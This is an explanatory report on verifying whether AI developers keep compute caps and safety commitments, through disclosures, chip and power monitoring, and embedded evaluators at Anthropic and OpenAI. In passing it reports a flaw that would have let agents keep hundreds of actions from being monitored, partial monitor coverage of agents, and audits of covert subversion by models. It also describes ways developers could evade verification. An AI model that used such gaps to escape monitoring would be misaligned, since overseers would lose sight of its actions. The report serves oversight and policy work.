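| 17% | 11–23%: proves neither compliance nor breach | 16–18%: proves compliance |
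| 27% | 21–33%: proves a breach | 25–29%: proves a breach |

Six percentage points seems the more natural reading, because the main worry is compute missing from the capabilities share, and the missing amount could be large even if the reported share is small. On that reading, any reported share between 14% and 26% is inconclusive.

The table also treats the margin as a maximum. If the margin is instead a 90% range, with errors that follow a bell curve centered on zero, a report of 17% leaves about a one-in-five chance that the developer exceeded the cap, which is too low for an accuser who must show that a breach was more likely than not. A report of 27% would make a breach about 97% likely, and probably more, since a developer has little reason to exaggerate its capabilities share.

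An error of six percentage points is a bigger problem for stricter caps. A developer would have to report 9% or less to prove that it had kept to a 15% cap. The AI Futures Project's August proposal would have left only 5% of compute for capabilities work, and a developer couldn't prove that it had kept to that limit even by reporting zero.

An error of six percentage points can also be a lot of compute when the total is very large. If a developer has the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, 6% is about 102,000 H100s. In the worked example of an outside estimate, 100,000 chips were enough for a run of 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. So a disclosure with this error could show fairly well how a developer divided its compute, but it couldn't rule out a single training run above a cap of 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

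### Liability for a false report

Exceeding a cap and publishing a false figure are separate wrongs. A developer that truthfully reports 27% has broken a 20% cap without misleading anyone. If it reports 17% after careful but mistaken classification when the true share is 21%, it has broken the cap but may have a defence to a charge of making a false statement. If it knew the true share was 21%, it has committed both wrongs.

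Dean and Larsen want developers to publish the figures where the law punishes misreporting. They would start by adding the disclosure to each developer's framework under California's SB 53. A developer that stopped publishing would then be breaking its framework, and a false figure might be a misleading statement about its compliance. But the law's good-faith exception might protect an honest mistake. The developer could also drop the disclosure by revising the framework and publishing a justification.

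SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is small compared with what developers spend on compute. Anthropic's compute cost $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, so $1 million would have paid for about half an hour of it. Even if a court treated every fortnightly report as a separate violation, a year of false reports would cost at most $26 million, or about 13 hours of compute.

Dean and Larsen would therefore move the disclosure as soon as possible into financial filings, or into a regulation with penalties large enough to deter. In the United States, senior executives must certify a listed company's regular financial reports, and investors can sue over false statements in them. They generally have to show that the statement mattered to them and that the company knew it was false or was reckless about whether it was true. A developer could well lose such a case over a concealed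 data centre, but probably not over one borderline project.

A developer could accurately report the use of its own data centres while a partner did capabilities research for it elsewhere. Dean and Larsen recommend that developers state explicitly that they have not done capabilities work on outside compute or labelled it as something else, which would make a misleading report much harder to defend as literally true. They accept that executives might still lie, or that staff might deceive them, but they expect that a chief executive and board who could be liable for the figures would want the company to check them carefully.

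### Benefits and costs

Lifland's main argument for the scheme is that nearly every rule for slowing AI development depends on it. A developer can evade a compute cap, a ban on unapproved training runs or a waiting period like Anthropic's 14 days by doing the forbidden work on chips that nobody is watching. Even a rule that requires a safeguard, such as monitoring, fails if the developer can switch it off on hidden chips. This is a persuasive argument for accounting for all of a developer's compute, but a weaker one for publishing the shares, which Lifland considers less necessary than verification.

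In the blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) add that developers could use the disclosures to show rivals that they are slowing down, and that regulators could write rules faster if companies had already tested the process. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They published quickly because they considered the situation urgent, and are "not very confident in any given detail".

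The bookkeeping may not cost much. According to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), developers probably already track their compute meticulously to control costs and plan capacity, and the main difficulty would be sorting it by use. Leaving a margin for error could cost more. To be sure of proving it had kept to a 20% cap, a developer might have to hold its capabilities share to 14%. For Anthropic, that six-point gap would equal about $540 million of its compute bill for the first half of 2026. The company could use that compute to serve customers, whose demand it can't fully meet, but it would have to give up research that the cap allowed.

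Developers can also object that the disclosures would expose trade secrets. A sudden rise in the capabilities share could reveal to rivals that a large training run had begun, and a description of a research project could give away the idea behind it. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, considers the commercial risks of sharing information about AI research manageable and says companies should share more of it. But it opposes legal mandates to publish that information, and would limit compulsory publication to information about managing risks. Reporting confidentially to a regulator instead would protect a developer's secrets, but rivals and the public would have to trust the regulator's word that the developer was complying.

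The transcripts that an auditor wants to read would also contain some customers' secrets. The AI Futures Project suggests using AI systems as auditors, because the company can delete their memories afterwards. This would protect customers only if the auditor's report left out their secrets, and somebody would still have to check that the AI auditor was reliable.

Amodei has a different objection, which concerns the cap more than the disclosures. Lifland explains in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that Amodei prefers to block models that reach certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety and security, while the AI Futures Project favours limiting compute. Lifland argues that Amodei's approach would need compute audits too, because a regulator that blocked a training run would have to make sure it wasn't continuing elsewhere.

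### Whether anyone has adopted it

No developer had publicly adopted the scheme by early December 2026. The White House accord commits its signatories to outside audits of their safety controls, but Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that it sets no detailed technical standards for what auditors must test. California has passed laws on AI auditors, but they don't require any developer to hire one. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026), auditors who assess companies' controls for complying with state law will have to register from 2029 and keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. Governor Newsom has since brought some of the laws' deadlines forward by about a year. If these rules covered compute audits, an accuser could consult the auditor's evidence years after a disputed training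 run.

Anthropic has come closest to a real disclosure. Besides publishing the snapshot of its compute allocation, it gave figures for its compute spending in its October filing for a share listing. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculated that serving paying customers took at most 27% of the total in the first half of the year, while training, research and internal use took at least 66%. Free access to Claude could have cost at most the remaining 7% or so. Gan counts everything except paying customers and gets at least 73% from the same accounts.

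None of these figures could show whether Anthropic had kept to a 20% cap on capabilities research, because the accounts combine capabilities research with safety research and the company's own use of Claude. The figures are also in dollars and aren't broken down by type of chip, so outsiders can't reliably convert them into compute. The filing also doesn't fully show how much capacity Anthropic has on order. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) reported that the company had redacted the total value of its commitments, so an auditor would need to see the contracts.

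## Hardware evidence when the records are not trusted

An auditor who thinks a developer has altered all its records to agree with each other needs evidence that the developer could not easily have changed. Researchers have proposed collecting it from the chips, the cables that connect them and the power supply. They designed most of these methods for two rival governments policing a treaty. A regulator dealing with a company in its own country has an easier job, but could use many of the same methods.

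### The prover and the verifier

In these designs, the prover runs the chips, and the verifier assumes the prover may be lying. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) treats the prover as a "covert adversary" that wants to break the rule but will do so only if it can still appear to comply.

The verifier therefore only has to deter cheating, not make it impossible. Cankaya explains in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from being caught exceeds the expected gain. Deterrence depends on penalties as well as sensors, and fines as small as SB 53's would deter little even if detection were certain.

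The prover also has reason to distrust the verifier. A rival government might use an inspection to steal the model's weights, so the verifier has to check the work without seeing the weights, training data or code. Two rival governments also won't trust the same monitoring chip, since either might have tampered with it at the factory. Cankaya proposes that each side bring its own equipment and compare the results. A domestic regulator could probably accept an ordinary chip from a manufacturer it trusts, and punish any developer that tampered with it.

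### Four things to verify

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the verifier's task into four parts. Suppose a developer has promised to keep every training run below 10^26 FLOP and has declared one run of 6 × 10^25 FLOP.

| What the verifier has to establish | In this example | Evidence that could help |
|---|---|---|
| The developer did the declared work as claimed | The declared run used the stated code, data and number of steps | Training snapshots, re-running samples, zero-knowledge proofs |
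| The declared work complied with the rules | The run's total is under the cap | Calculations and tests on the verified records |
| The declared work accounts for all use of known data centres | Chips listed as serving customers weren't training another model | Network taps, telemetry, power measurements |
| The developer has no hidden data centres or chips | No other run took place elsewhere | Chip tracking, intelligence, whistleblowers |

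Scher and Thiergart suggest that the verifier account for known data centres by showing that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation, rather than by explaining every hour of every chip. Over 90 days, 100,000 chips provide 216 million chip-hours. If each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, a forbidden run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million of them. Once the verifier has confirmed that 68% of the hours went to permitted work, too few are left for that run. With 1.7 million chips, it would have to confirm about 98%.

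The main approach to finding hidden data centres, which satellites may miss, is still to track chips from the factory onwards. Scher and Thiergart note that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately, given access. Later chips might report their rough location, which a verifier could check by timing their replies to servers around the world. But companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips by 2023, and Shavit warned that governments might be unable to find many of them. No scheme can rule out training runs small enough to be done on the untracked chips.

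### Snapshots of training

Under Shavit's scheme, chips would record evidence that could be used against their owner. During training, each chip holds part of the model's weights in its memory. The chip's built-in software would copy those weights to the developer's storage at random moments, about once every ten days, and keep a *hash* of each copy. A hash is a short code computed from data. Anyone who has the data can recompute the hash, but nobody can recover the data from it, and changing a single number in the data changes the hash.

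The developer would also keep a transcript of each training run, including its data, settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would choose chips at random, look for signs of tampering and read the hashes. For each hash, the developer would have to produce a transcript that leads to the hashed weights, and the two sides would check it by securely re-running parts of the training. Shavit thought it plausible that a developer could not fake a transcript that passed this check. A genuine transcript would show how much compute the run had used and what data went into it, and the verifier would not need to see the data or the weights.

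A verifier could catch large runs with few inspections. A run of 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP would occupy about half of a developer's 100,000 H100s for a month, so Shavit estimates that inspecting about 60 chips a year would give a 90% chance of detecting it. For a run the size of GPT-3, at 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP, the same chance would require inspecting about 24,000 chips a year. These figures apply only to runs that reach at least twice the limit, because a snapshot taken before a run passes the limit does not show a violation. To enforce a cap of 10^26 FLOP, the verifier would have to set its threshold at half that and inspect about twice as many chips.

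The scheme is still only a design. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, point out that even the H100 has no sealed log, and that whoever controls the computer around the chip can reset or forge its counters. Shavit also had no reliable way for a chip to detect whether it was running training or other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, and so expected some chips to need exemptions.

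### Network taps and re-running samples

Cankaya's proposal moves the recording out of the chips, so it could work with the hardware developers already have. The verifier places taps on the cables that carry data in and out of each group of a few hundred chips. Each tap computes hashes of the traffic and sends only the hashes to the verifier. The developer keeps the traffic and a list of which job each part came from.

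Suppose one stretch of traffic contains a customer's question and the model's answer. Months later, the verifier can pick that stretch at random and demand the data behind its hashes. The data goes into an isolated room in the developer's building, where computers belonging to the developer, the verifier and a third party each run the model on the same question. If they all reproduce the recorded answer, and the job was of a permitted kind, the room releases only confirmation that those hashes are in order. The verifier never sees the question, the answer or the model.

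Exact reproduction is difficult because AI chips round numbers slightly differently depending on how the software groups the work. Cankaya argues that the developer can solve this by recording a few details, such as the chip type, the software version and how many requests the chip processed together.

If 300 random checks, chosen in proportion to compute, find nothing wrong, the verifier can be 95% confident that the developer misdeclared no more than 1% of the recorded work, however much there was. With 3,000 checks, that 1% falls to 0.1%. For a fleet of 1.7 million H100s over 90 days, 1% is about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so 300 clean checks would be good evidence that the developer had not disguised a run of 10^26 FLOP as something else. They would not be evidence about work that the taps didn't record.

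Taps are better suited to monitoring models that are serving customers than to monitoring training, because training requires thousands of chips to exchange huge volumes of data. To monitor a training run, the verifier would have to treat the whole cluster as one group or tap much faster links. Stock exchanges already use similar equipment to record trading traffic. Cankaya wants the whole system to cost less than 10% of the price of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. But the complete system exists only as a working draft, which Cankaya published so that specialists could find its mistakes.

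### Fingerprinting a whole data centre's traffic

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes hashing all data that enters or leaves a data centre. A device would sit on every cable to the outside world. A passive optical splitter would give the developer a copy of whatever the verifier received, so the developer could confirm that it contained only hashes.

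The verifier could later demand the data behind any hash and check whether the declared work explains it. The hashes cover only data that left the building, so a developer could still run forbidden training inside. Under a compute cap, that would be a breach even if the model never left. The device's main purpose is to make hidden work less useful, because a developer gains little from a model it can't move or offer to customers.

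The design may not fully achieve even that. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, a fully used cluster of 200,000 chips could still leak about 40 megabits a second, enough to move a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Re-running the model's outputs exactly would prevent most of this leakage. The device also has to be the only way for data to leave, so somebody has to guard the building. As of April 2026, the design had not been demonstrated in hardware, though the researchers thought a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months.

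### Telemetry from the chips

Telemetry is the stream of readings a chip gives about its own operation, such as temperature and power draw. These readings can indicate what kind of work the chip is doing, but they can't identify a particular model. Training takes about three times as much computation per token as inference, and it has a different pattern of power and memory use.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested how well such readings reveal training. They made 1,404 runs of 162 workloads on nine models of Nvidia GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200, using about 117 GPU-hours. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as scientific simulation and video processing. The researchers recorded nine readings from each chip once a second, then fitted a classifier that combines the votes of 400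 decision trees to predict whether the chip is training a model.

The classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It caught 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of everything else. It was also at least 99.4% accurate on ordinary workloads run on GPU models that were not in its training data. Accuracy fell when the developer knew how the classifier worked, to between 43% and 87% in the hardest tests. The experiments used at most eight chips at a time, whereas a frontier run uses tens of thousands. The small scale may not be a weakness, since the classifier did especially well when several chips worked together.

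The counter readings contain no weights, data or code, though they might reveal to a rival when a large training run began. Collecting them doesn't slow the chips down. They are hard to trust, because a developer that owns the servers could send false ones. Rahman and Tajdari therefore say the chips would need a tamper-resistant way to read the counters, signed transmission of the results and protected monitoring software.

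The method is closest to practical use when the developer rents its chips. A cloud company that controls the server's operating system can take the readings itself, and the counters are already available on Nvidia's chips. The cloud company would still need to be willing to report a large customer.

Monfared and colleagues tested measurements that don't depend on a chip's counters. The verifier sends the chip a puzzle and times the answer, which takes longer if the chip is busy. A slow answer can suggest that someone is using a supposedly idle chip, but it can't show what they are using it for. Monfared and colleagues describe their measurements as indicators of use rather than proofs.

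### Measuring the power from outside

A verifier that owns the sensor doesn't have to trust the developer's counters. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to the power supply of a single H200 and fitted a detector to recordings of permitted work only, so that it would raise an alarm whenever the current looked different. The detector caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

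One false alarm is too few to give a precise rate, but if 100,000 chips each produced one every 8.8 hours, the verifier would receive more than 11,000 an hour. The detector also depends on a clean recording of permitted work. If that recording is faulty, the detector can miss training while appearing to work normally. Kimpson suggests testing the detector with known training, which exposes some of these faults, but not all.

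A single meter for the whole building would be much simpler to install. Chips in a large training run compute together and then pause to exchange results, so the building's power draw rises and falls about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses this pattern to detect training. In simulations where no one tried to hide the training, the method detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. At that rate, a verifier who checked every five-minute period separately would get about three false alarms a day at each site.

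Both methods reveal very little about the developer's models. Neither is ready for a real case, because Kimpson tested one chip running a small model, and the study of whole buildings used no measurements from a real data centre. Other equipment with a similar cycle could also set off the building's meter, because it responds to the rhythm rather than to training itself.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

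A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical way to convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A developer might use one to prove that it trained a model on the data it had declared and used less than 10^26 FLOP, while keeping the data and the model secret. The verifier would then not need to process the developer's secrets on a computer of its own.

These proofs take an enormous amount of computing to produce. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) cites an estimate that proving a training run with existing methods would multiply its cost by about 500,000. One of the best current systems takes almost 15 minutes to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters, and a frontier run involves millions of passes through a much larger model.

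Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose that the developer prove only a sample of its training steps. Before training, the developer publishes hashes of its data and of the model's design and starting weights. It publishes more hashes as training proceeds, while taps record the traffic between servers. The auditor then chooses steps at random, and the developer must prove that the procedure it committed to produces the results it recorded.

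They estimate that this would add 2–10% to the cost of a training run the size of Llama 3.1 405B, mainly because the chips would have to do their arithmetic in a fixed order. They think a working version would take about 36 months, and they list 13 unsolved problems. The design does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning or training across several data centres, so it would miss much of what leading developers do.

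Even a flawless proof about the declared run would not show that it was the only one.

### What a regulator could use now

Published work on these methods consists of designs, simulations and fairly small experiments. Interest is growing, and *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers and engineers met in May to discuss how outsiders can obtain trustworthy evidence about AI systems. But Baker and colleagues expected that developers could probably get around both chip features and external devices until researchers made substantial progress.

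A regulator deciding a case this winter would have to rely mostly on physical inspection, which Scher and Thiergart argue can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. Inspectors could count the chips, ask cloud companies for telemetry, and watch the developer re-run selected jobs. This would expose far more of the developer's secrets than Cankaya's isolated room, so the regulator would need strict confidentiality rules. It would also do little to reassure a foreign government.

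### Why a flag is not proof

Suppose a verifier checks 10,000 jobs, of which 10 are forbidden, with a detector that is right 98% of the time on both kinds. On average, the detector will flag 9.8 of the forbidden jobs and 2% of the 9,990 permitted jobs, which is about 200. About 5% of the roughly 210 flagged jobs will therefore be forbidden.

In general, if p is the share of jobs that are forbidden, d is the share of forbidden jobs that the detector catches and f is the share of permitted jobs that it wrongly flags, then

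$$P(\text{forbidden} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{p\,d}{p\,d + (1-p)\,f}$$

Here p is 0.001, d is 0.98 and f is 0.02, which gives 4.7%. With the rates that Rahman and Tajdari measured, the verifier would flag about 316 jobs, and only 3% of those would be forbidden. If 1,000 of the 10,000 jobs were forbidden instead of 10, 84% of the 98% detector's flags would be correct. The verifier rarely knows how common breaches are, so it can't tell from the detector's accuracy alone how likely a flag is to be correct.

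The detector is much more reliable when it doesn't flag a job. On average, only 0.2 of the roughly 9,790 unflagged jobs would be forbidden. That figure can't be relied on if the developer has found a way to lower the detection rate.

Even a correct flag may not show that a developer broke a compute cap. The detectors described above flag training or undeclared work, but a cap forbids only training above a certain size. If a developer secretly trained a model on 1,000 chips for 90 days, the run would total about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, far below a cap of 10^26. The developer would still have made a false declaration, and the verifier would have good reason to look for more.

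### The second check

When a job is flagged, the verifier should check it with a different kind of evidence. Re-running part of the job is a good choice because it tests what the chips computed, while telemetry shows only what the work looked like. Re-running would take a lot of computing for 10,000 jobs but much less for 210.

| Second check on the 210 flagged jobs | Forbidden jobs still flagged | Permitted jobs still flagged | Share of flags that are right |
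|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.8 | 200 | 5% |
| An independent test that is right 98% of the time | 9.6 | 4 | 71% |
| Re-running that catches every forbidden job and wrongly flags 1 permitted job in 1,000 | 9.8 | 0.2 | 98% |

The error rates for re-running are illustrative, since nobody has measured them in a working system. A second detector using the same telemetry would help much less than the table suggests, because its errors would not be independent of the first detector's.

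Re-running can also fail for innocent reasons. Cankaya points out that a mismatch doesn't show whether it was caused by cheating, a random hardware fault or a mistake in the checking software. If the verifier treats every mismatch as a violation, false accusations will soon destroy the agreement, but if it always accepts "malfunction" as an explanation, a cheater has a permanent excuse. Cankaya therefore wants the two sides to test the system for typical false alarms beforehand, and to agree on stages of investigation that end in a finding of either technical error or malice.

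Cankaya leaves the content of those stages open because it is partly a political question. For a regulator and a company, a sensible order might be:

1. Repeat the re-run on different machines with different software. A random fault should disappear, and so should a mistake that only one program makes.
2. Check more work from the same chips and the same period. An isolated error is unlikely to recur, but a false declaration that covers a month of training will produce many mismatches.
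3. Ask the developer for the job's code, its settings and the name of the person who started it, and compare these with the original declaration.
4. Inspect the chips and sensors for tampering, and interview the staff who ran the job.
5. Add up the compute of all the undeclared work and compare the total with the cap.

The developer may fail to cooperate, for instance by saying that it has lost the data behind a hash. Under Cankaya's scheme, it then fails the check outright because it had agreed to keep the data. Shavit compares a refusal to cooperate with a refusal in a financial audit, where it counts as a sign of guilt. Baker and colleagues add that an agreement can make non-cooperation itself a violation. The verifier could then prove that violation without showing what the missing data contained.

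## Evaluators working inside the company

For many safety commitments, compute records and chip sensors can't establish whether the developer complied. If a developer promised to test every model for help with biological weapons before releasing it, a log might show that somebody ran a job called "bio-eval" on 40 chips, but not whether that was the promised test or whether anyone read the result before the release. An *embedded evaluator* is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with continuing access to its systems or staff. The evaluator can open the results and question the people who ran the job.

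### Tests, safeguards and exceptions

To check that a developer ran a test, an evaluator needs to know which version of the model the developer tested. Suppose staff finished testing on 3 March, trained the model further until 20 March, and then released it. Even if the system card reported the results accurately, the developer might have broken a promise to test what it releases. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) calls this kind of checking confirmatory assessment, in which an outsider examines how the developer ran its own tests and whether those tests support its conclusions.

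Checking that a safeguard was switched on can be harder, as a failure at Anthropic shows. In May 2025 the company began deploying models with classifiers that block help with biological weapons. Until April 2026 those classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 50,000 vetted contractors used the platforms. A setting intended only for Anthropic's employees had turned off both the blocking and the logging, according to the Russian-language report *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026). Anthropic later used another model to search all the conversations. The model flagged 1,197 as suspicious, and Anthropic found no clear malicious use.

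Nobody outside Anthropic could have discovered this monitoring gap. An evaluator inside the company might have missed it too, because the affected conversations never reached the monitoring systems. The evaluator would have had to compare the raw conversations with the monitoring logs to notice that millions were missing. Anthropic said the discovery made it think other unknown problems were more likely. Whether the gap was a breach depends on whether the safety framework in force allowed exemptions for vetted contractors.

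A safeguard can also cover only part of the work. At Anthropic, roughly half of the text that AI agents process passes through one of the company's monitors at some point, and staff review about 50 cases a week by hand, according to rud.is (2026). A company could fairly say "We monitor our agents" whether its monitors covered half of the text or all of it, but an evaluator can measure the coverage.

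Evaluators can try to defeat a safeguard as well. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, and Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that the researchers found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw affecting its live safeguards, but the researchers had not verified the fixes. A flaw like this proves that the safeguard could have failed, but proving that it did takes a record of an agent using the flaw, which may not exist if the flaw also stops the recording.

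Exceptions are the hardest to trace. If a framework lets a senior manager waive a test, the evaluator can look for the signed waiver. But a manager who tells a colleague to release the model now and test it next week may leave only a chat message, or no record at all. To prove this kind of exception, an evaluator needs to read staff messages or talk to staff freely.

### Four levels of assurance

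"Auditors examined the company" could mean that they spent a week reading documents or that a permanent team had access to everything. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, January 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels so that readers can tell how much an audit could detect. The levels range from AAL-1, a time-limited audit of particular systems, to AAL-4, continuous verification that should remain reliable even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

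The table applies the levels to a promise to run a biological-weapons test before every release. The evidence in the last column is illustrative and not part of the proposal.

| Level | How far the auditor trusts the company | Evidence that the company kept the promise |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on what it provides | The test report for one model and the company's account of how it ran the test |
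| AAL-2 | Digs deeper but still assumes good faith | Reports and release decisions for several models, and interviews with the testers |
| AAL-3 | No longer takes honesty for granted | Logs that the auditor extracts itself, a repeat of the test on the released version, and a check for releases missing from the list |
| AAL-4 | Expects that it may be lying | Continuous, tamper-resistant records of every release and every test |

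An audit at any level can uncover a breach, since one missing test is enough to show it. The level matters much more when the auditor finds nothing, because a clean AAL-1 report is little evidence that the company hid nothing.

Evaluators often get too little time even for the lower levels. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological abilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate Astra before its release but got four, after narrowing its assessment, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Under AEF-1, a standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site at OpenAI. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, and one of the researchers later wrote that the agents' output was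 often wrong or overconfident, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

### Accenture and METR at Anthropic

Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator in mid-September 2026, a few days after Amodei's essay. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work. The evaluators are to have access comparable to an employee's, so they can observe training, speak with staff and examine how Anthropic builds and deploys its models.

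Anthropic pays Accenture directly. The two companies have also run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, and Accenture helps promote Anthropic's products to businesses. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess. This seems right, at least for reports that clear the developer. Accenture could lose money by accusing Anthropic of a breach, so an accusation would be unusually convincing and a clean report would be less convincing.

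In October, METR followed with six researchers, who also had employee-level access. METR relies on donations and takes no payment from AI companies. However, according to NPR, it has disclosed that it uses companies' models for free, that it shares a research centre with some of their staff, and that some of its people have close personal relationships with company employees. The field is small enough that an evaluator without such ties may also lack the necessary expertise.

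Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He pointed out that large banks, which Anthropic uses as its comparison, get whole teams of resident examiners. He expected the six to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. If their job is to certify that Anthropic keeps all its commitments, he is probably right. But six people could easily find one skipped test, particularly if an employee tells them where to look.

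Anthropic concedes that nobody has settled the standards for evaluators' access, reporting and funding. It has discussed further pilots with nonprofits, which would pay for their own work.

### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups on 16 November. thezvi quotes most of the terms.

| Assessor | What it examines | Access | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
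| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data, monitoring systems and approved staff | Two reports, with redactions |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Saved versions of the model, records of its attempts at tasks, and monitoring records, all from that run | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
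| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents and approved researchers | Findings, but no results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Lessons from the work, which is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

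Each group could produce useful evidence about OpenAI's models. Apollo will assess a claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, which bears directly on OpenAI's public assurances. METR can set its own priorities within the run it is examining. But as thezvi notes, none of the four is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. They could all finish their work without learning, for example, whether a manager had waived a test.

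Goodfire's work looks more like technical help than an audit. OpenAI reportedly considered buying the company for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned OpenAI down. Transluce may come closer to checking compliance in early 2027, when it and OpenAI hope to do a second assessment. It would last about eight weeks and cover how test results affect decisions to release a model.

### What staff tell the assessors

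Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo can't publish information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for two weeks in October. If OpenAI confirms it, Apollo can publish it. If OpenAI doesn't, but the monitor's logs have a two-week gap, Apollo can still publish the finding and cite the logs as evidence. Otherwise, readers learn only that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

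There are decent reasons for such a rule. Engineers misremember things, repeat rumours and describe systems they don't run. A formal attestation is also better evidence than an unnamed engineer's remark, because it is OpenAI's own statement and the company could be liable if it is false.

Both routes to publication depend on OpenAI. The company decides whether to attest, and it controls the logs that could make an attestation unnecessary. According to Mother Jones, it can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection". The rule works worst for spoken exceptions. If a manager told a team in a meeting to skip a test, no log could establish what the manager said, so Apollo could publish it only with OpenAI's agreement.

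A refusal is hard to interpret. OpenAI might decline because the engineer was wrong, because the engineer was right, or because its lawyers are reluctant to sign anything. Knowing how many requests OpenAI had received and refused would help readers judge. One refusal in 40 would suggest that it was avoiding that subject, and 35 in 40 that it refuses almost everything.

### Whether this is employee-like access

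Altman promised in September to match Anthropic's plan and spoke of "employee-like access". Critics say the November agreements fall far short of that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before the two can discuss anything substantive. Von Arx asked people to imagine working as an employee under those conditions and without access to Slack, where staff talk to one another.

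Mother Jones added that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of the assessors' teams. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assignment is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently dismissed, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly.

OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Its spokesperson said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list and have a way to obtain statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

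The critics are right about the access. METR has sensibly suggested asking whether an evaluator's access to code and infrastructure is comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. Apollo's access to models and training data might come fairly close, but its access to people does not, because an OpenAI employee doesn't normally need permission to talk to a colleague.

Proving that OpenAI broke the promise is harder, because Altman gave no date. OpenAI calls these agreements a first phase and can say that fuller access is still to come. That answer will become less convincing if the pilots end in the spring and nothing broader replaces them. An accuser could strengthen the case now by asking OpenAI for a date, since a refusal would be some evidence that it has dropped the plan.

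Companies restrict evaluators partly because they worry that evaluators could carry their secrets to rivals. In the summer pilot at OpenAI, both researchers had an escort on site and used company devices that never left the building. Those precautions protect secrets without limiting whom the evaluators may talk to. Restricting evaluators to a list of approved staff adds less security and gives the company more control over the findings.

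### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In its August 2026 risk report, which covers the period to 15 July, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low in February. On 20 October, METR published a review of the report's section on this risk, assessing whether "low" was the right rating.

METR's best guess was that it was, but it attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities and little to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that the methods used would detect a higher risk.

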